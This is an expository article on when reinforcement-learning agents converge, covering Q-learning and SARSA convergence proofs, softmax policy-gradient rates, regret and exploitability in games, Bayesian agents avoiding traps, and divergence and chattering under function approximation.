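# Do reinforcement-learning agents settle down? Convergence, exploitability and instability, alone and among other learners

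## What does it mean for a learning agent to settle down?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more likely. Researchers have used these methods to play Atari games and Go, to choose which advertisement a web page shows, and to fine-tune language models. Each reward can change the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour affects later rewards, so the agent isn't guaranteed to stop changing. It may settle on one fixed way of acting, cycle through several, or settle on one that another party can exploit. Distinguishing these outcomes requires terms from both reinforcement learning and game theory, and "convergence" has several meanings in each field.

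### The learning loop

In the standard setup, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent observes its current situation, called the state s, at each step. It then draws an action a from its policy π, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in that state. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′, and the process repeats.

What the agent tries to raise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

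G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so policies that reach it sooner have a slight advantage. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

Most of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the odds of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and never change. The smallest case, the bandit (named after the slot machine), has one state and a handful of actions, each with its own odds of paying out.

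Q-learning, one of the two basic methods, keeps a table of Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return that follows if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum runs over all actions b available in the next state s′. The expression in the large brackets is the error, which equals the reward the agent just received, plus the discounted value of the best it expects next, minus the value it had predicted. The learning rate η, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to keep exploring.

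One of Murphy's examples has three cells in a row and a reward of 1 for walking off the far end. All estimates start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode the agent walks off the end by chance, and the estimate for stepping forward from the third cell rises to 1. In the second episode the estimate for stepping from the second cell to the third becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third episode the estimate for stepping forward from the first cell becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After that these three estimates stop changing, because the third cell's equals the reward and each of the others equals 0.9 times the one ahead of it.

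The other basic method, policy gradient, skips the table of values and adjusts the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ (in a modern system, the weights of a neural network), and the simplest version of the method, REINFORCE, updates them after each episode:

θ ← θ + η × Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

The sum runs over the steps k of the episode. Gₖ is the return from step k onwards, and ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent took. So the larger the return that follows an action, the more the update pushes up that action's probability. The logarithm appears because the gradient of the expected return equals the average of the return times the gradient of the log-probability of the whole episode. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of this gradient and the agent needs no model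 of its environment.

Suppose a policy-gradient agent faces a bandit with two actions and chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ starts at 0, so both actions are equally likely. The agent tries the first action and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.05 and the probability to about 0.512. Each such step is noisy because it rests on a single sample, but as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, averaging over many episodes gives progressively more accurate improvements. The agent's probabilities change gradually, which matters for stability because a Q-learner that mostly takes the action with the highest estimate can reverse its behaviour when one estimate rises from 0.499 to 0.501 and passes another at 0.500.

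### Two meanings of a fixed reward

When people say that the reward in such a problem is fixed, they may mean either that the rule assigning reward doesn't change or that the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each outcome. Both are true of an MDP.

Even for one learner, it takes care to define when an environment is non-stationary, the usual word for changing. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, describe a bandit in which the first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. The second action has a hidden success rate, which a fair coin resets to either 0 or 1 before every round. Someone who sees the hidden rate would call the bandit non-stationary, because the rate changes about every other round. But the second action's rewards are independent and always come up half the time, so someone who sees only the rewards would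 call it stationary. Liu and colleagues conclude that the definition should depend on what an agent can experience, so two bandits that no agent could tell apart belong in the same class. Probability theory uses "non-stationary" differently. There, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) notes, a process is non-stationary when its periods differ in ways that can be predicted in advance, such as when rewards are lower at night than by day.

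Once somebody else is involved, the two meanings are no longer equivalent. In rock-paper-scissors, rock always beats scissors and loses to paper. But the average reward for playing rock is the opponent's probability of scissors minus the opponent's probability of paper, and that changes whenever the opponent changes policy. Murphy makes the general point that the probabilities one agent faces are an average over the policies of all the others, so they shift as the others learn, even if the underlying environment doesn't change. The same happens when users change their habits in response to a deployed system. A fixed reward rule is therefore not enough for a theorem that assumes an MDP to apply.

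### What can converge

In mathematics, a sequence of random numbers converges to z if, with probability one, it eventually comes within any chosen distance of z and stays there. A learning agent generates several sequences, and a claim of convergence can be about any of them.

Several things can settle down as an agent learns. One is its value estimates. When researchers say that Q-learning converges, they normally mean that the Q-values approach fixed numbers. Another is the last iterate, which is the policy the agent is using now. A third is the action frequencies, a kind of time average that gives the share of all rounds so far in which the agent took each action. A fourth is performance, the reward the agent can expect to collect. Practitioners mean this when they say that a learning curve has levelled off.

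An agent's value estimates and performance can converge while its choice of action does not. Suppose two actions both give a reward of exactly 1. The agent's estimate for the first action is slightly above 1 after even rounds and slightly below 1 after odd rounds, by an amount that shrinks toward zero, while its estimate for the second stays at 1. Both estimates converge to 1 and the reward is always 1, but an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate keeps switching forever.

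The gap between frequencies and policy causes more trouble. Here is an agent with two actions, heads and tails, that simply alternates:

| Round | Action | Current probability of heads | Share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | tails | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | heads | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | tails | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | heads | 1 | 0.60 |
| 6 | tails | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99 | heads | 1 | 0.505 |
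| 100 | tails | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column converges to one half, but the column beside it never converges, and the agent never plays heads with probability one half. Frequencies can also fail to converge if the agent switches less and less often. Suppose it plays one round of heads, two of tails, four of heads, eight of tails and so on. The share of heads is then exactly one third at the end of each run of tails and close to two thirds at the end of each later run of heads, however long the agent goes on.

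All of this assumes an environment state to check the policy against. Real agents often do not observe one, and they have finite memory. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) therefore define convergence in terms of the agent rather than the environment state. They define a bounded agent as a machine with finitely many internal states, a rule that updates the internal state after each action and observation, and a policy that maps the internal state to action probabilities. The internal state includes everything in the agent, including its memory, network weights and learning rate.

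Their behavioural definition uses the size, counted in internal states, of the smallest machine that could replace the agent from time t onwards and act identically in every possible future. This minimal size can only fall or stay level as t grows, and it cannot go below one, so it always reaches a limit. The agent has converged in behaviour once the size stops falling. In a bandit, an agent that has settled on one set of probabilities has a limiting size of one. In an MDP, an agent that has settled on one policy needs at most as many internal states as there are environment states. The definition is broad enough to include agents that loop for ever. The alternating agent in the table always needs two internal states, so it counts as converged from the first round, and only its limiting size distinguishes it from a settled bandit player, which needs one.

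Abel and colleagues define convergence in performance using distortion, the largest difference in expected future performance between two occasions on which the agent is in the same internal state. This quantity also never rises and always has a limit. An agent that settles on one policy in an MDP ends with zero distortion, but a Q-learner with too coarse a memory may not. In their counterexample, every action earns −1 in one of two environment states and +1 in the other, and the agent keeps a single set of Q-values for both. It can therefore be in the same internal state with quite different prospects, however long it trains. They also prove that the two kinds of convergence can happen at different times, in either order. They leave open whether a Q-learner with finite memory can converge in the classical sense, because it is unclear how an agent with finitely many internal states could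 keep shrinking its learning rate.

Whether an agent should converge is a separate question. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that the field tends to treat learning as finding a solution and then stopping, and they want it also treated as endless adaptation. That seems right for an agent whose environment keeps changing. The objection is weaker in an MDP, where an optimal policy exists and an agent that has found it has nothing left to adapt to.

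### Regret and equilibrium

A learning agent can converge without performing well. One measure of its performance is regret, which is the total reward that the best single action would have earned over the rounds played, minus the total that the learner earned.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose that over ten rounds the opponent showed heads seven times and the matcher broke even. The matcher would have earned 7 − 3 = 4 by showing heads every time, so the matcher's regret is 4, or 0.4 a round. Regret can also be negative. A matcher who guessed right all ten times would have earned 10, giving a regret of 4 − 10 = −6. A no-regret learner has an average regret per round that goes to zero or below, whatever the other players do. The calculation assumes the opponent's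 moves would have stayed the same, although a real opponent might have moved differently against a different player.

A learner's measured loss depends on the benchmark. Some authors compare the learner with an oracle that knows the hidden state each round. In the bandit with the coin-flip success rate, such an oracle earns 0.9 a round and the best possible learner earns 0.8, so even the best learner shows an unavoidable loss of 0.1 a round. Comparing the learner with the best fixed action avoids this problem in this bandit.

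A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent shows heads with probability q. The matcher then earns 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Unless q is one half, one of these is higher and the matcher should always play it, but then the opponent would gain by switching. So at the only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability one half. An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Murphy uses, both players defect at the only equilibrium and get −3 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them −1 each. Players who learn may also never reach an equilibrium, and may instead keep changing their policies in a cycle as they respond to each other.

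The alternating agent shows why the time average is weak evidence. When it plays as the matcher, its frequencies approach one half, the equilibrium value, but an opponent who has noticed the pattern shows the other face every time and wins ten rounds out of ten. The agent would have broken even by playing either face throughout, so its regret is 10, or one point per round.

For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Murphy gives a number for this kind of weakness, exploitability. Write J for player 1's expected reward:

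exploitability = ½ × ( best J that player 1 could get against player 2's policy − lowest J that player 2 could force on player 1's policy )

Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If the matcher in matching pennies plays heads 70% of the time and the opponent plays heads and tails equally often, the matcher can't gain by changing, but the opponent could switch to always playing tails and lower the matcher's average payoff from 0 to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The exploitability is the average of the two players' possible gains, ½ × (0 + 0.4) = 0.2. Finding the best reply is easy in this game but can be hard in large ones.

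### Stable, exploitable, unstable

Learning is stable if the last iterate approaches one policy and stays near it, and unstable otherwise. An unstable policy may approach a repeating cycle, keep changing without ever repeating, or follow value estimates that grow without limit. Behaviour is exploitable if another party can choose its actions to gain at the learner's expense. In games with more than two players, this is a looser version of the formula above.

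A stable policy can still be exploitable, because stability concerns whether the policy will keep changing and exploitability concerns how much others could gain against it now. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock is completely stable. The player's policy and action frequencies never change, and the limiting size, as defined in Abel and colleagues' 2023 paper, is one. But an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. An agent can also be unstable without being easier to exploit. If two actions earn it the same payoff against every opponent, it can switch between them forever without anyone gaining from the switching.

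An agent that always plays rock may have learned correctly. Suppose a Q-learner trains against an opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Rock earns an average of 0.4 a round, scissors 0 and paper −0.4. The agent's estimates approach those values, so it settles on rock, and the designer then switches learning off. Always playing rock is the best policy against the training opponent, but it loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

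## When does a single learner in an unchanging environment converge?

The Q-learner that settled on rock had an opponent with fixed habits, so it was in effect alone in an unchanging environment. Researchers have proved that several learning methods converge to the best possible behaviour in such an environment as the agent's experience grows without limit. Most of these proofs require the agent to keep trying actions that currently look bad. An agent that stops trying them too soon can settle on the wrong action.

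### The Q-learning theorem

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first detailed proof that it converges. Their theorem concerns an MDP with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, and an agent that keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. Let Q*(s, a) be the true value, the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Let ηᵢ be the learning rate the agent uses the i-th time it tries a given action in a given state. With probability one, every Q(s, a) converges to Q*(s, a) if, for each state and action,

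η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞  and  η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … < ∞

The learning rate ηᵢ = 1/i meets both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the squares of its terms add up to about 1.64. The first sum can be infinite only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this is a strong requirement, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random.

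The theorem doesn't otherwise restrict how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that acts at random forever still learns the right Q-values, even though it never uses them to choose an action.

### Why the errors shrink

The proof idea rests on an operation called the Bellman operator, T, which turns one table of Q-values into another. Write R(s, a) for the average reward and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving to state s′. Then

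(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, b)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions b. The true values Q* are the only table that T leaves unchanged.

Suppose no entry of Q is wrong by more than D. Then the highest entry in each next state is also wrong by at most D, because changing every number in a list by at most D can't change the largest by more than D. Averaging over next states can't increase the error beyond D, and discounting multiplies it by γ. So no entry of TQ is wrong by more than γD. With γ = 0.9, a worst error of 10 falls to at most 9 after one application of T, at most 8.1 after two, and so on towards zero.

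The simplest example has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-learning update is

Q ← Q + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9Q − Q) = 0.95Q + 0.5

Subtracting 10 from both sides shows that each update multiplies the error by 0.95. Applying T in full would multiply it by 0.9, but the agent moves only halfway to the new value each time. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches 0.5 after one update, 5.12 after 14 and 9.01 after 45.

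The agent generally can't compute T because it doesn't know the probabilities. But it sees one reward and one next state, and the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in that next state equals (TQ)(s, a) plus an error that averages zero. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, point out that storing a value for each action in each state helps because it puts the maximum inside the average over next states, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate. If the agent stored only one value per state, it would need the maximum of several averages, which it can't get from a single transition.

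Each update moves an entry part of the way towards TQ and adds some noise, which the learning rate η scales down. If the rates have an infinite sum, the weight on the starting estimate goes to zero. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, so half the starting error remains forever, even in a bandit with one action and no noise. Multiplying a random error by η multiplies its variance by η², so if the squares of the rates have a finite sum, the noise still to come eventually has almost no effect.

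*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) combines these facts in stages. Suppose that from some time on every error is below D. Once the remaining noise is small compared with D and the agent has updated every entry often enough to make its old value negligible, every error is below a number slightly larger than γD. The argument then repeats with this smaller bound. With γ = 0.9, one can choose the allowance for noise so that each stage multiplies the bound by 0.99. The bound is on the worst entry in the table, so a single entry that the agent stops updating can prevent all the others from converging. The proof also covers agents that choose what to explore based on their experience, which Tsitsiklis notes the 1992 proof implicitly ruled out.

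Watkins and Dayan's own proof instead uses a card game built from the agent's experience. Each experience is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order, with the starting Q-values on the bottom card. To take an action in some state, the player discards cards from the top until one matches that state and action, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the learning rate on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps looking for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting Q-value. The agent's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the stack grows, the odds in the game approach those of the real MDP, so the Q-values approach Q*.

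*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives a nearly self-contained version for readers who want every step.

### How fast, and how close

None of this limits how long a stage can take. In the one-state example, a learning rate of 1/i satisfies the theorem, but the i-th update then removes only a fraction 0.1/i of the error. Getting the estimate from 0 to 9 takes about five billion updates, compared with 45 at a constant rate of 0.5. A rate of 1/i^0.6 also satisfies both conditions and needs only about 300 updates, so two agents with the same guarantee can differ by a factor of more than ten million in how long they take.

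The constant rate did well because the example has no noise. Suppose instead that an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and that γ = 0, so the true value is 0.5. At a constant learning rate η, the estimate gets close to 0.5 and then keeps fluctuating around it. The variance of its error settles at 0.25 × η/(2 − η), so the typical error is about 0.11 with η = 0.1 and about 0.035 with η = 0.01.

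This can also affect behaviour. If a second action always pays 0.45, an agent with η = 0.1 will repeatedly switch to it when the estimate for the better action falls below 0.45, and switch back only after exploration has raised that estimate again, so its last iterate doesn't converge. A designer may still prefer a constant rate, because an agent whose learning rate has fallen almost to zero can hardly respond if the environment does change.

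### When behaviour converges as well

For the agent's choices to become optimal, it must also explore less and less. But if exploration fades too quickly, the agent tries some actions only finitely many times and the theorem no longer applies.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed how to satisfy both requirements. They studied SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the highest Q-value. SARSA is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of what the agent does, including its exploration. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA's Q-values and policy both converge to the optimum if the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state and the probability that it takes the action with the highest Q-value approaches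 one. They also assume the usual conditions on learning rates and that the agent can reach every state from every other.

One schedule that works is to explore with probability c/n on the n-th visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1. These probabilities go to zero but have an infinite sum, so exploration becomes very rare without ever stopping for good. With c = 0.5, the agent makes only about seven random choices in its first million visits to a state. The same schedule also makes a Q-learner's behaviour converge.

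If an agent never stops exploring, Q-learning and SARSA can lead to different policies. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.9. For an agent that never explores, moving right from one of the states is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9. For an agent that explores half the time, moving right is worth 58.6 and moving left 58.8, because moving right leads to a state where an exploratory action can bring a large penalty. Q-learning still ranks moving right higher because its values leave out the effects of future exploration. SARSA's values include them, and Singh and colleagues prove that for a common class of exploration rules SARSA converges to the best policy available to an agent that has to explore in that way.

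### Policy gradient

For policy gradient, the standard results concern a softmax policy, which has one parameter θ(a) for each action in each state and chooses action a with probability proportional to e^θ(a). In a bandit, an agent that knew the exact gradient would make the update

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the average reward of action a and r̄ is the average reward of the whole policy. The update favours actions that do better than the current average, but it's proportional to π(a), so a good action that the policy rarely takes gets only a small push.

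Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that exact updates of this kind still reach the optimal policy in any finite MDP, provided that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state during training. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) states that the result holds for any constant learning rate up to (1 − γ)³/8, which is about 0.0000001 for γ = 0.99.

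Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, then worked out how fast the policy converges. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible is at most 1/(c²t) after t updates, where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. They prove that c is always above zero and that the gap can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, so in the long run halving the gap takes about twice as many updates.

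The constant c can matter more than the rate. Mei and colleagues ran the exact updates on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. From the second start, the first update pushes toward the 0.9 action more than four times as hard as toward the 1.0 action, because the policy takes the 0.9 action five times as often. Once the policy mostly takes the 0.9 action, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action's advantage over the average is only about 0.1.

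Convergence can take far longer in MDPs with many states. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* reports that for any γ above 0.96 there are MDPs in which softmax policy gradient needs exponential time or worse to bring the gap below even a fixed level. In practice, such an agent would appear to have converged to a poor policy.

A common remedy, entropy regularisation, adds a bonus for randomness, which stops any action's probability from approaching zero. Mei and colleagues show that the learner then converges exponentially fast, but to a policy other than the optimal one. With a bonus of strength 0.1 in their three-action example, the learner eventually takes the best action only about 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. Designers can reduce the bonus over time, though Mei and colleagues proved only partial results for that case.

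All these results assume exact gradients, but a real agent has to estimate them from samples. Suppose the two-action agent from the previous section, which starts with even odds, has rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and a large learning rate of 10. If it tries the worse action first, that action's probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.989, and the agent will wait more than ninety rounds on average before it tries the better one. Mei and colleagues note that starting from equal probabilities protects the exact method but isn't enough when the gradients are noisy.

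### Settling on the wrong action

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.4 and another always gives 1. A Q-learner starts with both estimates at zero, never explores, and happens to try the first action first. Its estimate for that action becomes positive while the other stays at zero, so it never tries the second action. The first estimate converges to the correct value, and the agent's policy and performance also converge, but the agent receives 0.4 a round when it could have received 1.

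Random rewards can have the same effect on an agent that does explore at first. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. An agent that tries each once and then always takes the action with the higher average will reject the better action forever in at least one run out of five. Trying the better action three times first lowers the chance of rejecting it right after those trials to about 10%, but no fixed number of trials brings it to zero. The theorem doesn't cover agents without explicit exploration, but Singh and colleagues point out that some have done very well in practice, including the strongest backgammon program of the time.

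A Bayesian agent can avoid a better action for a different reason. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest expected return. Suppose it knows that the first action gives a reward of 0.4 every round. Its prior gives a 70% chance that the second action is a trap that makes every reward zero from then on, and a 30% chance that it gives a reward of 1 every round. In fact it gives 1. With γ = 0.9, taking the first action forever has an expected return of 4, while trying the second has an expected return of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent stays with the first. The first action gives 0.4 whether or not the trap exists, so taking it provides no evidence about the trap, and the agent's estimate stays at 70%.

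Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) collects results showing that an agent can learn the value of its own policy even in environments far more general than MDPs, as long as the true environment is among a countable set of candidates. The agent in the example already has this on-policy value convergence, since it predicts its own rewards perfectly, but that doesn't help it if it never tests the alternatives. Leike also shows that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically, including AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers all computable environments.

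More exploration would correct this agent, but if the trap were real, the agent would lose everything by testing it once. Leike proves that Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were the true one, eventually does as well as the optimal policy. In the example, it would sooner or later test the second action. However, the proof compares the agent only with the best that can still be achieved, so an agent already in a trap counts as doing as well as the optimal policy because no policy could do better from there. To show that Thompson sampling also has low regret, Leike has to assume that the environment allows recovery from mistakes.

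Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, make this idea of recovery precise. They consider environments where, roughly, an agent that makes k possibly bad moves before learning how the environment works can still catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. For any countable set of such environments, they prove that a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. These environments include every finite MDP in which some policy keeps returning to every state. The Q-learning theorem needs something similar, because an agent can't try every action infinitely often if one of them traps it where it can't try the others again. Watkins and Dayan's version lets the agent's experiences come from separate starts, so a designer can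 restart a trapped agent.

### What the guarantees assume

The first six rows below apply to tabular Q-learning, and the others to the results named in them.

| Assumption | Why the result needs it |
|---|---|
| The odds of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and never change. | The true values Q* stay in one place while the agent learns. |
| States and actions are finite in number, and each pair has its own table entry. | Correcting one entry doesn't disturb the others. Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without such a table. |
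| The discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode. | The Bellman operator shrinks the worst error. |
| Rewards are bounded, or at least have finite variance. | The noise can average out. |
| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which requires a way back from mistakes. | No entry stays wrong and holds up the rest. |
| The learning rates have an infinite sum, and their squares have a finite one. | The starting estimates lose their influence, and so does the noise. |
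| For optimal behaviour in SARSA or Q-learning, exploration fades to zero but never stops. | The policy converges along with the Q-values. |
| For softmax policy gradient, gradients are exact and training can start in any state. | The best action's probability stays above zero, and the policy improves in every state. |
| For a Bayesian agent, the prior gives the true environment a positive probability. | The agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate. |

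## Why can a single learner still diverge when it has to approximate?

The Q-learning theorem requires a separate table entry for every state and action. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements, so no table could hold them and no agent could visit them all. Agents for large problems use function approximation, which means that they compute all their estimates from a limited set of shared parameters. In the linear version, the designer describes each state and action by a list of numbers x(s, a), its features, and the agent learns one weight per feature. Q(s, a) is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and after each step the agent changes the weights w by

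w ← w + η × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ) × x(s, a)

A neural network has far more weights and learns its own features. Sharing weights across states lets the agent estimate the value of states it has never visited. But correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, possibly including the one the agent is using as its target.

### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) analyses an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. It has two states, and the first leads to the second. The states have the features 1 and 2, so an agent with a single weight w estimates their values as w and 2w. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is w = 0.

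Suppose the agent updates only the first state. Its error is 0 + γ × 2w − w, or (2γ − 1)w, so each update gives

w ← w × (1 + η(2γ − 1))

With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent raises w to 1.08 to move toward this target, but this also raises the second state's value to 2.16 and the target to 1.944, so the error grows from 0.8 to 0.864. After 100 updates, w has grown about 2,200-fold. If w starts at exactly zero, it stays there, but from any other start it moves away, which is why *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls zero a repelling equilibrium in a similar two-state example.

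A smaller learning rate only slows this divergence, because the factor exceeds 1 for every positive η when γ is above 0.5. Even learning rates of 1/i, which meet the conditions of the convergence theorem for tables, let w grow without limit. In other cases, divergence comes from steps that are too large. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example with one state, one action, zero reward and a feature of 10. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, each update multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.5 × 100 × 0.1 = −4. With any positive learning rate below 0.2, the weight would shrink toward zero.

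### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination behind the two-state example the deadly triad. Its three parts are function approximation, bootstrapping (learning from one's own estimates of later states) and off-policy learning (using data from a policy other than the one the agent is evaluating). Removing any one of them stops the divergence in the example:

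- With a table, the two values are separate numbers. Starting from 1 and 2, the first moves to 1.8 and stops. That is still wrong, but both values go to zero once the agent updates the second state too.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is the return the agent actually receives, which is always zero. Each update then multiplies w by 0.9.
- With on-policy data, the agent updates the second state as often as it visits it. If that state leads back to itself, each update there multiplies w by 0.96. Two such updates for every update of the first state give 1.08 × 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.995, so w shrinks. One isn't enough, since 1.08 × 0.96 ≈ 1.037.

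*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain why the backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded while the weights in Leemon Baird's 1995 six-state example grew without limit. TD-Gammon bootstrapped and approximated, but it learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating. The survey concludes that any two of the three parts are safe together. *Learning to Play* (2026) disagrees, noting that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed two can be enough to cause divergence. The on-policy guarantee that Murphy cites covers only linear approximation.

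Murphy says the problem arises because bootstrapping methods usually don't minimise a fixed objective. An agent reducing a fixed error could make progress with small enough steps, but with bootstrapping each step also moves the target. Baird proposed gradient descent on the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which converges, though to a different answer.

### How often deep Q-learning diverges

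The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games, combines all three parts of the triad. It uses a neural network, bootstraps, and trains on stored experience from earlier policies. To investigate why it works, Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted any larger estimate as soft divergence.

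No run produced values that grew without limit, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, where estimates often passed a million before falling back below 100. Runs with unrealistic values tended to score worse. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, so values might still diverge in longer runs.

Each part of the triad affected the rate of soft divergence. When the agent bootstrapped after one step, 94% of Q-learning runs diverged softly, compared with 21% when it summed ten steps of real rewards first. Training more heavily on surprising experiences, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Larger networks diverged softly more often than small ones (67% against 53%), even though larger networks can represent the values more accurately and generally scored higher.

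The most effective single change was a target network, a copy of the network that the agent uses to compute targets and refreshes only occasionally. With double Q-learning, which combines a target network with a correction for overestimated values, the rate was about 10%. But a target network doesn't stop the two-state example from diverging. If the agent learns until its error is zero between refreshes, w grows by a factor of 1.8 at each refresh.

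### When the policy keeps switching

In a milder failure, called chattering, the weights stay bounded but the policy never settles. Geoffrey Gordon found this in 1996 in SARSA with linear approximation. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) repeats his test. The agent first chooses between two actions, upper and lower. The upper action leads to a state where the next reward is −2, and the lower to one where it is −1. The approximator has a separate value for each of these two actions but one shared value for the two later states.

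While the agent prefers the upper action, the shared value falls towards −2, which lowers the upper action's value too. The agent rarely updates the lower action's value, so that value stays higher and the agent switches to the lower action. The shared value then rises towards −1, and both actions' values approach it because both actions lead to a state with that value. Once the two are almost equal, a small fluctuation can make the agent prefer the upper action again.

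*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Dimitri Bertsekas, explains policy oscillation by dividing the space of possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy (the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate). The policy oscillates when the weights keep crossing a boundary between regions. It can keep switching even as the weights converge to a point on the boundary. Bertsekas warns that there is no guarantee that any policy in the cycle is good.

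Gordon argued that shrinking the learning rate only slows chattering, but in the experiments of *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025), chattering disappeared after some time. It is hard to tell from a finite experiment whether chattering has stopped or the switches have become too rare to see. A more reliable remedy is to make the policy change gradually with the estimates. Linear SARSA provably converges if the policy is smooth enough, but such a policy takes bad actions more often.

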